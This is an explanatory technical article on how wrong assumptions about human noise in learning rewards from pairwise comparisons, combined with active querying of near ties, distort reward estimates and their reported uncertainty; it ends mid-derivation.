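# Wrong assumptions about human noise when rewards are learned by active querying

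## Learning a reward from a person's choices between two options

Preference-based reward learning is a method for finding out what a person wants from a machine by asking them to compare options. The machine shows two options, such as two routes for a robot arm or two replies from a chatbot, and the person picks the better one. From many such picks, a statistical procedure infers a *reward function*, which gives every option a number that is higher the more the person likes it. Roboticists adopted comparisons because the alternatives are hard for people. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, noted that people find it hard to demonstrate a good motion on an arm with many joints, and hard even to say how much numerical reward a motion deserves. They proposed asking which of two motions the person prefers.

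People make mistakes when they compare options, so the procedure needs a *noise model*, an assumption about how often they err and on which questions. Questions also take time to answer, so many systems choose each one for how informative its answer should be, which is called active querying. Active querying tends to select pairs that the person finds nearly equal. People err most often on those pairs, so the noise model has more errors to account for.

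Suppose a household robot carries things past obstacles, and a wider berth is safer but slower. The robot must learn θ, the number of seconds of delay that one more centimetre of clearance is worth to a particular person. It asks "would you wait x seconds for one more centimetre?" and the person answers yes or no. The *reward difference* between accepting and declining the offer is d = θ − x, in seconds. If θ is 5 for this person, d is 3 for an offer at 2 seconds and −3 for an offer at 8. An offer at 5 is a tie, with d = 0.

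The person does not compute any of this and will sometimes answer against their own interest. The usual noise model gives the probability of a yes as

P(yes) = σ(β(θ − x)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic curve, which climbs from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at zero. The *rationality coefficient* β sets how steeply the curve climbs. In the example, β is 1 per second, so the person says yes to a 2-second wait 95% of the time, to a 4-second wait 73% of the time, and to a 5-second wait half of the time. A person with a larger β would choose more reliably, and one with β = 0 would say yes half of the time, whatever the wait.

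### One answer, one update

The robot starts with a *prior*, its distribution of belief over θ before the person answers any questions. Suppose it considers only five values, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 seconds, and gives each a probability of 0.2. It offers a wait of 4 seconds and the person says yes. For each value, the *likelihood* is the probability of a yes under the noise model if that value were the true θ. To apply Bayes' rule, the robot multiplies each value's prior probability by its likelihood, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. The result is the *posterior*, which serves as the prior for the next question.

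| θ (seconds) | Prior | Likelihood of a yes at 4 s | Posterior after the yes | Posterior after a further no at 6 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 9 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.04 |

The yes does not rule out θ = 3, because a person with that value would accept a 4-second wait about one time in four. The belief in θ = 3 falls to 0.09, but later answers can raise it again, as happens here when the person turns down a 6-second wait.

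Multiplying likelihoods across questions also assumes that each answer depends only on the current question and the person's reward, not on earlier answers. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) states this assumption explicitly. Tired or inattentive people violate it, and they also break the logistic rule in other ways, which the next section distinguishes.

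### The general form

Real tasks involve more than one trade-off. The standard approach describes each option ξ by a list of measured features φ(ξ), for instance average speed, distance from the lane centre and distance from other cars, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(ξ) = w·φ(ξ).

Learning the reward then means learning the weights w. For two options A and B, the reward difference is d = w·(φ(A) − φ(B)), and the person picks A with probability σ(βd). Statisticians call this rule the Bradley-Terry model, and roboticists often call it Boltzmann-rational choice, after a physics formula of the same form in which β is the inverse of temperature. Some robotics papers call β itself a temperature, although raising it makes choices less random. In the robot example, the features are clearance and delay, with weights θ and −1.

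Fixing the weight on delay at −1 sets the scale of the weights w. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, point out that w and any positive multiple of w imply the same true preferences, so they confine w to vectors of length at most 1. The choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and w, so doubling every weight and halving β leaves them unchanged, and no number of answers could separate the two. A learner that omits β from its formulas therefore still makes an assumption about how reliable the person is, because it sets β to 1 in whatever units its features and weights have.

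### Volume removal and identical options

Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general, so practical systems choose greedily. They score every available question against the current posterior, ask the one with the highest score, update the posterior and repeat. These systems differ mostly in the score they use.

Sadigh and colleagues scored questions by *volume removal*. Picture the belief as a volume spread over all candidate weights. Each answer multiplies the belief at each candidate by a likelihood below 1, which shaves some of the volume off, and the score of a question is the volume that its answer should remove on average. For a question with two possible answers the score works out as

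1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p),

where p is the learner's overall probability of a yes, averaged over its belief. The score peaks at ½ when p = ½, so the rule amounts to asking whatever question the learner finds hardest to predict.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that a question with identical options gets the maximum score, even though the answer gives no information about the weights. If A and B are the same motion, the reward difference is zero whatever the weights are, so every candidate predicts a 50–50 answer and p is exactly ½. With K options, the maximum is 1 − 1/K, and K copies of one motion attain it in the same way. The printed proof squares the probabilities before averaging over the belief, whereas the sampled criterion averages first, but the bound holds in either order.

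Volume removal had nonetheless worked in practice. Bıyık and colleagues' explanation is that the score has many local peaks and the search usually stops at one that is more useful than the global maximum. Even then, the options may be too close to tell apart. In their example, a robot believes the person's preferred speed is between 0 and 10 metres per second and offers a choice between 4.9 and 5.1. The answer would in principle halve the range, but nobody can see the difference between the two speeds.

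### Information gain

The remedy that Bıyık and colleagues proposed was to score questions by *expected information gain*, the amount by which the answer should reduce the learner's uncertainty about the reward. They measure uncertainty by entropy, in bits, on which scale a fair coin toss carries 1 bit and a foregone conclusion 0. The gain can be rewritten as a difference between two uncertainties about the answer:

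gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w).

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer, given everything learned so far. The second is the person's uncertainty, which is how unpredictable the answer would remain if the weights were known. Subtracting the second term removes the unpredictability that comes only from the person's noise. Two identical options score 1 − 1 = 0, the lowest possible value. A question scores close to 1 bit, the most that a yes-or-no answer can carry, when half of the candidate weights predict one answer with near certainty and the other half predict the opposite answer with near certainty. Volume removal gives both questions the same score.

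The difference appears in the clearance robot example once the robot can vary the centimetres as well as the seconds. The table uses β = 1 throughout. An answer is wrong if the person chooses the option with the lower true reward, and the rate of wrong answers is an average over the stated range of belief.

| Belief about θ | Offer | Volume removal score | Learner's uncertainty (bits) | Person's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Wrong answers |
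|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even over 0–10 s | 1 cm for 5 s | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 14% |
| Even over 0–10 s | 0.01 cm for 0.05 s | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0002 | 49% |
| Even over 4–6 s | 1 cm for 5 s | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 38% |
| Even over 4–6 s | 1 cm for 2 s | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 5% |
| Even over 4–6 s | 10 cm for 50 s | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 7% |

The queries in the first two rows test the same exchange rate, 5 seconds per centimetre. Volume removal gives them the same score, but information gain is several thousand times higher for the visible offer.

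Bıyık and colleagues compared the two criteria on four simulated tasks: an abstract linear system, a driving simulator, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a Fetch robot arm reaching past obstacles. They simulated answers from 100 people, each with a randomly drawn weight vector, and used both criteria to choose questions from pools of 500,000 random ones. The learned weights aligned with the true ones faster under information gain on all four tasks. When the simulated people had to pick one of the two options, they also gave fewer wrong answers on average to the questions chosen by information gain.

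| Task | Wrong answers, information gain | Wrong answers, volume removal |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| Driving | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Tossing | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| Fetch arm | 3.5 | 5.1 |

Questions chosen by information gain were only slightly easier to answer than questions picked at random, so it would be an overstatement to say that the criterion favors easy questions for their own sake. Volume removal produces unusually hard questions, while information gain mostly avoids them and leads to faster learning.

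Fifteen participants answered questions in the driving and tossing simulations, and twelve answered questions with a physical Fetch robot. Each answered 30 questions, half from each method in shuffled order, and rated how easy each choice was. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. In driving and tossing, these questions also included significantly fewer pairs that participants could not tell apart, and participants preferred the behaviour the robot learned from their answers to them. The study is small, and it probably overstates how reliably an ordinary user would answer, because the experimenters had asked participants to rank the features beforehand to make them more consistent. The tests with simulated people also favour the method, because those people answered by the logistic rule that the learner assumed.

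Choosing each question greedily by information gain has no special theoretical justification. The 2019 paper claimed a guarantee that this comes close to the best possible sequence of questions, but the 2020 journal version by Bıyık and colleagues withdrew the claim because the guarantee requires adaptive submodularity, a property information gain lacks. Volume removal has such a guarantee, but only for the volume removed, which is a poor measure of what the learner has found out, as the identical options show. Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh adopted information gain in their later work because it gave consistently better results.

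### Why the questions drift towards ties

Early questions can be both informative and easy. When the robot believes only that θ lies between 0 and 10, offering one centimetre for 5 seconds divides the candidate values in half, and most of them are well away from 5. A person whose θ is 1 or 9 hardly hesitates. Bıyık and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations, where choosing questions by information gain reduced wrong answers most among the early questions.

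As answers accumulate, the posterior narrows around the true value, and the same offer becomes less informative. Once the posterior is confined to 4–6 seconds, every remaining candidate is within a second of a tie at x = 5. The expected rate of wrong answers rises from 14% to 38%, and the gain per question falls from 0.54 bits to 0.06. An easier offer is even less informative. At 2 seconds the person answers correctly 95% of the time, but every remaining candidate predicts a yes, so the gain drops to 0.01 bits.

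The calculation behind this is short. When the posterior is narrow, the expected gain of a one-centimetre offer, in natural units rather than bits, is approximately

½ β² σ(βd)(1 − σ(βd)) Var(θ),

where Var(θ) is the variance of the posterior and d is the reward difference at its centre. The factor σ(1 − σ) measures the steepness of the logistic curve. It is 0.25 at a tie, 0.20 at a difference of one second (with β = 1), and 0.05 at three. An answer can distinguish two neighbouring values of θ only if it is more likely under one than under the other, and that contrast is greatest where the curve is steepest. So the best one-centimetre question for a learner that has nearly finished is the one the person finds hardest. This is a different kind of tie from the identical options that trap volume removal. Identical options tie for every possible θ. The offer at 5 seconds ties only for a person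 whose θ is 5, and the answers locate θ by revealing where the yeses give way to noes.

The last row of the first information-gain table shows a way to delay the drift. Offering ten centimetres for 50 seconds tests the same exchange rate but makes every reward difference ten times larger, which reduces wrong answers to 7%. A learner that maximises information gain will pick such high-contrast pairs if they are available. But a corridor may not have room for a ten-centimetre change, and the reward may stop being linear over such a range. Any fixed set of options has some largest contrast, and once the posterior is narrow compared with what that contrast can resolve, near ties are the most informative questions left.

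Active querying can also favor near ties outside robotics and under criteria other than information gain. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) study how to choose response pairs for training the reward models that steer language models, and assume that pairs with small reward differences are the most informative. They aim to predict the preferred response correctly on every pair in a pool, so their greedy rule picks the pair with the largest value of confidence-interval width minus estimated reward difference. In one example with n pairs, one pair has a small reward difference ε and the rest have a difference of 1. A rule that uses only interval widths needs on the order of n/ε² labels, while theirs needs about n + 1/ε², ignoring logarithms, because it collects only a few labels for each clear pair and uses the rest on the near tie. Their proofs and their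 rule both assume that the labels follow the chosen model of how people choose.

### The two jobs of the noise model

The method uses the logistic rule both to select queries, by computing both terms of the information gain from it, and to interpret the answers, by using it as the likelihood in Bayes' rule. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that query selection depends on the rule when they say that the accuracy of their model of the person limits how well the method can find questions that people can answer confidently.

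If the robot assumes a rationality coefficient of β̂ = 3 per second for the person whose true β is 1, it reads too much into their answers. After the first yes, at 4 seconds, the correct model lowers the belief in θ = 3 from 0.20 to 0.09. The overconfident model lowers it to 0.02, because under that model a person with θ = 3 would say yes to this question only one time in twenty. The wrong coefficient also distorts the estimates the robot uses to select questions. When the belief is confined to 4–6 seconds, the robot calculates with β̂ = 3 that asking about one centimetre for 5 seconds will yield 0.33 bits, about six times the correct figure. It also expects 21% of the answers to be wrong, when the true rate is 38%.

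A system can use one formula to choose questions and another to interpret the answers. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, for example, speed up the sampling of their posterior by replacing the logistic likelihood with min(1, e^d), where d is the reward difference in favour of the chosen option. Under that substitute, a yes at 4 seconds supports θ = 5, 7 and 9 equally, whereas under the logistic rule it supports θ = 9 about a third more strongly than θ = 5. Most systems, though, use a single assumed curve for both tasks, so a mistake in it affects the learned reward through both the choice of questions and the interpretation of answers.

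## Six ways people's answers differ from the assumed noise

Suppose the household robot assumes the logistic curve with a rationality coefficient β̂ of 1 per second, and questions several people who all have θ = 5 but make mistakes in different ways. Three numbers describe how far a person's answers depart from the robot's assumption. The probability of a yes at a tie shows whether the person switches from mostly yes to mostly no at the right place. The slope of the choice curve at the tie shows how well answers there can distinguish neighbouring values of θ. The error rate on an easy question shows how often the person makes a mistake to which the robot assigns almost no probability. The easy question here is a wait of 11 seconds for one centimetre, where d is −6 and the right answer is no.

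In the table, Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which has an S shape like the logistic's but flattens out sooner. The last row uses offers of ten centimetres for 50, 50.5 and 56 seconds, which have the same reward differences as one centimetre for 5, 5.5 and 11 seconds. D is the total size of the differences between two options, measured in seconds of delay.

| How the person answers | Probability of a yes | Yes at a tie | Slope at the tie (per second) | Wrong answers at d = −0.5 | Wrong answers at d = −6 |
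|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the robot assumes | σ(d) | 50% | 0.25 | 38% | 0.25% |
| Lower rationality, β = 1/3 | σ(d/3) | 50% | 0.083 | 46% | 12% |
| Normal curve (unit probit) | Φ(d) | 50% | 0.399 | 31% | one in a billion |
| Normal curve, stretched to match the slope | Φ(0.627d) | 50% | 0.25 | 38% | 0.009% |
| Lapses, γ = 0.1 | 0.05 + 0.9σ(d) | 50% | 0.225 | 39% | 5.2% |
| Position bias, b = 0.4 | σ(d + 0.4) | 60% | 0.24 | 48% | 0.37% |
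| Indifference zone, δ = 1 s, coin flip inside | ½ inside; σ(d − 1) above it, σ(d + 1) below it | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0.67% |
| Indifference zone, δ = 1 s, always yes inside | 1 inside; the same outside | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0.67% |
| Noise that grows with D, ten-centimetre offers | σ(10d/D) | 50% | 0.025 | 49% | 36% |

Lapses, which are answers given at random whatever the options, distort answers most on easy questions. A person who lapses 10% of the time still says yes to half of the ties, and the slope there hardly changes. On the 11-second offer, the same person errs with probability 0.052, about 21 times the 0.0025 that the robot's noise model predicts. Position bias and indifference distort answers most near ties. A bias of 0.4 raises the share of yeses at a tie from 50% to 60%, but adds only about a tenth of a percentage point to the error rate on the 11-second offer. An indifference zone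 can make the curve completely flat at a tie, but adds less than half a percentage point on the easy offer. Because active querying drifts towards ties, it reduces the learner's exposure to lapse errors but increases its exposure to bias and indifference.

### A wrong coefficient or a wrong curve

The *overestimation ratio* k is the assumed rationality divided by the true one, β̂/β. For the person with β = 1/3, k is 3. If k is above 1, the learner gives every answer too much weight. If k is below 1, it gives answers too little weight and needs more of them. A wrong coefficient misstates the slope and can badly misstate the error rate on easy questions, as the 12% in the table shows. The probability at a tie is still 50%, so a wrong coefficient does not by itself favour yes or no there.

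Researchers often choose β to give a plausible error rate. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024), for example, tunes β so that about 95% of simulated answers agree with the reward function. However, the β that gives a particular error rate depends on the questions. A β of 1 gives 95% correct answers on 2-second offers, but reaching 95% on 4-second offers would take a β of about 2.9.

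The *link function* is the curve that turns a reward difference into a choice probability. The normal curve is the natural choice if people misjudge the reward difference by a normally distributed amount. In standard units, it is much steeper at a tie than the logistic curve, with a slope of 0.399 against 0.25, but that gap is mostly a matter of scale. Stretching the normal curve to match the logistic slope at a tie brings the two within two percentage points of each other everywhere.

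The two curves still differ on rare mistakes. On the 11-second offer, the logistic curve predicts one wrong answer in about 400, and the stretched normal curve predicts one in about 12,000. A learner that assumes a normal curve therefore changes its estimates much more after a single wrong answer to an easy question. If most questions are near-ties and the slope is right, the choice between the two curves makes little difference.

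### Lapses

With a lapse rate γ, the person ignores the options a fraction γ of the time and picks at random:

P(yes) = γ/2 + (1 − γ)σ(βd).

The probability of a wrong answer then never falls below γ/2, however large the reward difference. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) assumed a γ of 0.1 when they trained simulated robots and Atari players from contractors' comparisons of short video clips. They reasoned that human raters have a constant chance of error, even when the difference is extreme. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark whose simulated teachers range from random to perfectly rational depending on β, instead flips answers with probability ε, which has the same effect as a lapse rate of 2ε.

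A learner without a lapse term treats a random answer as strong evidence. Suppose the person with θ = 5 absent-mindedly accepts the 11-second offer. Under the logistic rule, a person with θ = 11 would accept it half of the time and a person with θ = 5 only one time in 400, so the answer favours 11 over 5 by about 200 to 1. Allowing for 10% lapses reduces the ratio to about 10 to 1.

The learner can also go wrong by fitting β to easy questions. To explain a 5.2% error rate on 11-second offers without assuming any lapses, it would need a β of about 0.48, less than half the true value. It would then underestimate how informative answers near ties are. The information from an answer at a tie is proportional to the square of the slope, so a person with 10% lapses still provides 81% of the information that the lapse-free person does.

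### Position bias

A person may lean towards the option on the left, the one they see first, or the answer yes. A constant b inside the curve represents the leaning:

P(first option) = σ(βd + b).

In the example, accepting the offer is the first option. With b = 0.4, the whole curve shifts by 0.4 seconds, so the person is equally likely to say yes or no at 5.4 seconds instead of 5. Someone with no bias and a θ of 5.4 would answer one-centimetre offers with the same probabilities. A robot cannot distinguish these two people however many such offers it makes, if acceptance always comes first, and if it assumes no bias it will learn a θ of 5.4.

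Experiments on perception have the same ambiguity. Linares, Aguilar-Lleyda and López-Moliner (2019), in *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making*, asked people whether a striped pattern pointed up or down relative to an imagined mark. A person who presses "down" too often may see the pattern as tilted or may favour that key, and either bias shifts the choice curve by a constant. The researchers separated the two by moving the imagined mark to the other side, which reversed the key that went with each direction of tilt. This reversed the shift caused by favouring a key but not the shift caused by misperceiving the pattern.

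Of 32 participants, 15 significantly favoured one response and 30 had a perceptual bias. In the first experiment, the perceptual bias was on average about three times as large as the response bias. Adding lapses improved 14 of the 34 models fitted in that experiment, and three of those 14 needed different lapse rates for the two answers. Unequal lapses behave partly like a position bias. For example, someone who lapses 10% of the time and always says yes when lapsing accepts 55% of ties.

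These were judgments of tilt, not preferences, so the frequencies are weak evidence of how many people would show a position bias when comparing robot motions. But they make it hard to assume that b is zero. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017), in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, also cite studies of several senses in which presentation order changed people's answers.

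### Indifference

A person may not care about half a second either way, or may be unable to notice it. An *indifference zone* of half-width δ covers every reward difference between −δ and δ. In the simplest version the person flips a coin inside the zone, and outside it follows the logistic rule, counting only the distance beyond the edge:

P(yes) = ½ if |d| ≤ δ, σ(β(d − δ)) if d > δ, and σ(β(d + δ)) if d < −δ.

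With δ = 1, every offer between 4 and 6 seconds gets a random answer, so the robot cannot use these answers to locate θ within that range. On the 11-second offer, the person answers as if the difference were 5 seconds instead of 6, and the error rate stays below 1%.

Many people give a default answer inside the zone instead of choosing at random. If they always say yes there, they say yes every time to both the tie at 5 seconds and the offer at 5.5, where the right answer is no. Under the formula, the person is then, oddly, certain just inside the zone's edge and undecided just outside it. Real answers presumably change more gradually.

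García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana's model has that gradual change. In their account, the person first forms a noisy impression of the difference and is undecided if the impression falls within certain bounds. When the experiment allows only two answers, the undecided person guesses, not necessarily evenly. Translated into reward differences, with a logistic curve in place of their normal one and a probability κ of guessing yes, the rule is

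P(yes) = (1 − κ)σ(β(d − δ)) + κσ(β(d + δ)).

With even guessing and δ = 1, the slope at a tie is 0.197, lower than 0.25 but far from zero. The curve has a nearly flat stretch only when the zone is wide compared with the noise. *Stuck on a Plateau?* applies the model to judgments of which of two signals came first. It describes a plateau at chance level that response bias can raise or lower.

If the undecided person always guesses yes, κ is 1 and the formula reduces to σ(β(d + δ)). This is the same as a position bias of βδ, so yes-or-no answers cannot distinguish an indifferent person with a default from a decisive person with a bias. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana found that the confusion persists even with plenty of data. They simulated 880 answers for each of 2,000 sets of true values and recovered the bounds of indecision very poorly from two-option answers, but much better when the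 simulated people could also report being undecided.

The default can also be the person's previous answer. *Continuous Carryover of Temporal Context Dissociates Response Bias from Perceptual Influence*, on judging durations, models people who repeat their last answer whenever the difference falls below a threshold. When the options are nearly tied, such a person gives runs of yeses or noes that depend on the order of the questions, which violates the assumption that each answer is independent of the earlier ones.

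Even people with no indifference zone can have persistent habits. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of someone who takes a longer route to work four days in a row. If the reward is known, the usual noise model treats these as four unrelated slips and still predicts the shorter route on the fifth day. Their alternative model learns a person's habits during play. In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, it predicted real players' actions far more accurately than the usual model. They studied sequences of actions rather than answers to comparisons, but the concern applies to all six departures, because a learner that multiplies likelihoods counts ten answers that reflect one habit as ten separate pieces of evidence.

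### Noise that depends on the query

In the formulas so far, two pairs with the same reward difference produce the same error rate. Real comparisons can differ in difficulty even then. It is easy to choose between two phone plans when they differ only in the monthly fee, and harder when one has a cheaper handset, a higher monthly fee and dearer data, even if the total saving is the same. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, propose that the choice probability depends on the reward difference relative to how unlike the options are:

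P(A) = G(d/D), where D = Σ |wᵢ(φᵢ(A) − φᵢ(B))|.

G is an increasing curve. D is the sum of the absolute differences on each feature, weighted by how much the person cares about that feature. The ratio d/D is 0 at a tie. It reaches 1 when A is better on some features and worse on none, because then there is nothing to trade off.

One of their examples has three features of equal weight. The options (10, 7, 9) and (3, 15, 5) have totals of 26 and 23, so the reward difference d is 3, and the feature differences add up to D = 7 + 8 + 4 = 19. Replacing the first option with (3, 14, 9) keeps its total at 26 but lowers D to 5. This raises d/D from 0.16 to 0.6, so the choice should become easier even though the reward difference is the same. The logistic rule with a single β predicts the same error rate for both pairs.

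To test the idea, Shubatt and Yang asked people to pick the cheaper of two phone plans for a hypothetical customer. The plans had two to four kinds of cost, and the customer's budget and data use were given, so the researchers knew the right answer and the exact saving. Each participant made 50 choices, ten of them on repeated problems. In near-dominance problems, where one plan was better on almost everything, people contradicted their earlier choice about 5% of the time. The rate was more than four times as high in problems with the lowest ratios.

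Across 662 problems, the fitted error rate fell from 32% at a ratio of 0 to about 6% at a ratio of 1. A low ratio can mean a small saving as well as a difficult trade-off, but adding the dollar saving to the regression left this relationship unchanged, and the saving itself had an estimated effect of zero. This is good evidence that people make more errors on difficult trade-offs even when the reward difference is the same, because the experimenters set the payoffs and did not have to infer them.

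Shubatt and Yang found the same pattern in choices between lotteries and between payments at different dates. Across nearly 10,000 lottery problems, inconsistency rose from 16% at the highest ratios to almost 30% at the lowest. In both domains, they had to estimate the reward differences from the choices themselves, so the control is weaker.

The exact formula has weaker support than the general pattern. In the phone-plan data, the model captured about 70% of the variation that a flexible predictor could explain. Several other measures of dissimilarity fitted about equally well overall, but the data strongly rejected their predictions of errors in dominance problems.

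Dividing by D undermines the robot's use of ten-centimetre offers to avoid near ties, because these offers multiply both D and the reward difference by ten. The ratio stays the same, so if Shubatt and Yang's rule holds, the expected error rate for a belief spread evenly over 4–6 seconds stays at about 38% instead of falling to 7%. In the last row of the table, where the reward difference is −6, the ten-centimetre offer gets a wrong answer 36% of the time, while the robot expects 0.25%.

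The rule cannot be right for very small differences, because it implies that trading 0.01 centimetres of clearance for 0.05 seconds is as easy to judge as trading 1 centimetre for 5 seconds. Shubatt and Yang assume that people can easily rank the options on each feature, but nobody can do that when the clearances differ by only 0.01 centimetres.

In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) propose a noise model in which people struggle to compare items that are either nearly identical or very different. They represent a person's preferences by an ideal point and assume that the person prefers whichever item is closer to it. The person misjudges each item's squared distance from the ideal by an amount proportional to that squared distance. Nearly identical items are hard to compare because their distances are almost equal, and very different items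 are hard because the misjudgments are large. The earlier models they review keep the noise coefficient constant, divide it by the distance between the items, or let it decay exponentially with that distance. A constant coefficient favours queries with items far apart, but answers to those queries are unreliable under their model. They assume that people are less confident in both cases and do not measure it.

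If noise grows with dissimilarity, a β fitted on random pairs may be too high for the pairs an active learner selects. In many random pairs, one option is better on most features or the two differ mainly on one, and people answer these reliably. A learner that maximises information gain under constant noise tends to select pairs whose options differ a lot but whose advantages and disadvantages nearly cancel under its current estimate, so d is small and D is large.

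Suppose the robot measures β = 1 on one-centimetre offers near 5 seconds and then selects ten centimetres for 50 seconds. If its belief is spread evenly over 4–6 seconds, it expects 0.76 bits from the answer. Under the rule in the last row of the table, the person's effective β is only 0.1, so k is 10 and the expected information is about 0.06 bits. A learner that selects pairs more alike than the calibration pairs would instead underestimate β, at least until the differences become too small to see. Shubatt and Yang assigned problems to people at random, so their results support the mechanism but do not show how large k would be for an active learner.

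## How asking near ties magnifies a wrong noise assumption

When the household robot offers a wait equal to its current estimate of θ, a yes suggests that θ is higher and a no suggests that it is lower. The robot uses its noise model to infer how much higher or lower. A robot that assumes a large β̂ expects a steep choice curve, where even a small gap between θ and the offer would produce lopsided answers, so it interprets a given majority of yeses as a small gap. If the person's real curve is shallower, the gap is larger than the robot thinks. The robot then makes its next offer in the wrong place and misreads the new answer in the same way.

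### From the likelihood to a step size

Suppose the robot has offered one centimetre for x₁, x₂, … xₙ seconds, and record each answer as y = 1 for a yes and y = 0 for a no. Leaving the prior aside, the most likely value t is the one at which the expected number of yeses equals the actual number:

Σ (yᵢ − σ(β̂(t − xᵢ))) = 0.

Near a tie the logistic curve is almost straight, with σ(z) ≈ ½ + z/4. Substituting this and solving for t gives

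estimate = (average offer) + (4/β̂)(share of yeses − ½).

Now let each offer equal the estimate that preceded it. Multiplying the equation by n, and subtracting the same equation for n − 1 answers, leaves

new estimate = old estimate + (4/(β̂n))(y − ½),

where n counts the queries so far, including the latest. With β̂ = 1, the first answer moves the estimate by 2 seconds, the tenth by 0.2 and the hundredth by 0.02. With β̂ = 4, every step is a quarter of that size.

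A bell-shaped prior centred on the first offer acts like n₀ extra queries made there, so n + n₀ replaces n in the step. With a prior standard deviation of 2 seconds and β̂ = 1, n₀ is 1. *Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models*, a review of experimental design, treats n₀ as a tuning parameter that has no effect in the long run but can matter a great deal in small samples.

Statisticians have studied this recursion since 1951, when Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro proposed a method for finding the input at which a noisy response averages a target value. In the robot's case, the input is the wait and the target is an even split between yes and no. Lai and Yuan (2021) note in their review, *Stochastic Approximation*, that for a straight-line response with an assumed slope, refitting to all the data gives the same estimate as taking a single Robbins-Monro step. So the analysis still applies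 if the robot keeps all its old answers and refits every time.

### Reported error and actual error

Under the assumed model, each answer to a tied query gives information β̂²/4 about θ, so after n such queries the robot calculates a variance of 4/(β̂²n).

To find the actual variance, write e for the error of the estimate. When the offer misses θ by e, the person's share of yeses differs from one half by about βe/4. On average, then, the nth answer removes a fraction 1/(kn) of the current error, where k = β̂/β is the overestimation ratio. The answer also adds fresh noise with variance 4/(β̂n)². For k below 2, these two effects settle into a balance in which

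actual variance ≈ (k/(2 − k)) × reported variance.

The table compares both variances with 4/(β²n), the variance that a robot with the right β would achieve. The last column shows how often the robot's nominal 95% interval would contain θ.

| k | Reported variance | Actual variance | Actual ÷ reported | True coverage of a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 1.56 | 1.04 | 0.67 | 98% |
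| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 95% |
| 1.25 | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.67 | 87% |
| 1.5 | 0.44 | 1.33 | 3 | 74% |
| 1.75 | 0.33 | 2.29 | 7 | 54% |

A wrong coefficient affects the estimate itself fairly little. Its variance is only a third larger than the best possible at either k = 0.5 or k = 1.5. The reported variance is affected much more. At k = 0.5 it is three times too large. At k = 1.5 it is three times too small, so a system that stops asking once its reported uncertainty is low enough would stop too early.

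At k = 2, the actual variance is roughly log n times the reported variance, so the ratio between them grows slowly without limit. When k is above 2, the error shrinks only as n^(−1/k), while the reported standard error still shrinks as n^(−1/2). With k = 4, going from 10 queries to 1,000 cuts an existing error by a factor of about 3.2 but cuts the reported standard error by a factor of 10.

The actual variance is a published result. Chung (1954) proved in *On a Stochastic Approximation Method* that the estimates settle into a bell curve, but the proof's conditions excluded yes-or-no answers because a probability cannot keep rising with the input. Hodges and Lehmann (1956) removed that restriction in *Two Approximations to the Robbins-Monro Process*. Their proof gives the spread of typical errors but does not rule out rare, very large errors that would raise the average squared error further.

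Lai and Robbins (1979), in *Adaptive Design and Stochastic Approximation*, built a general theory that covers step sizes based on an assumed slope. As Lai and Yuan restate the theorem, the actual variance is 1/(t(2 − t)) times the best possible, where t is the assumed slope divided by the true one and lies between 0 and 2. The robot assumes a slope of β̂/4 where the true slope is β/4, so t equals k. Dividing the actual variance by the variance that a preference learner would report gives the factor k/(2 − k), which follows from the theorem but is not part of it.

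*The Root Finding Problem Revisited* (Yu, Banerjee and Ritov, 2025) tabulates these slow rates for the Robbins-Monro method. In the robot's notation, the rates change at k = 2, as above. *The Proximal Robbins-Monro Method* (2015) states that the procedure can be arbitrarily slow if the step sizes are even slightly misspecified. That is too strong for this case, because a robot that overestimates β by 50% still learns at the usual rate. The slow rates appear only when it overestimates β by a factor of two or more.

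### Anchoring on early queries

Suppose instead that the robot decides in advance to make every offer at 4 seconds, while θ is 5 and β is 1. The person says yes 73% of the time. A robot with β̂ = 2 estimates θ as 4.5, because a person with that coefficient would say yes 73% of the time if θ were 4.5. With β̂ = 4, the estimate is 4.25. When β̂ is k times β, the estimate covers only 1/k of the distance from the offers to θ, and more answers do not correct the error.

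In this design, the variance the robot reports correctly describes how much repeated runs would scatter around 4.5. Much the same is true of other fixed sets of near-tie offers, with their average in place of 4. If that average equals θ, a wrong β̂ does not harm the estimate or its error bar.

Adaptive querying feeds the shortfall back into the next question. After n queries,

estimate ≈ (average offer) + (1/k)(θ − average offer) + noise.

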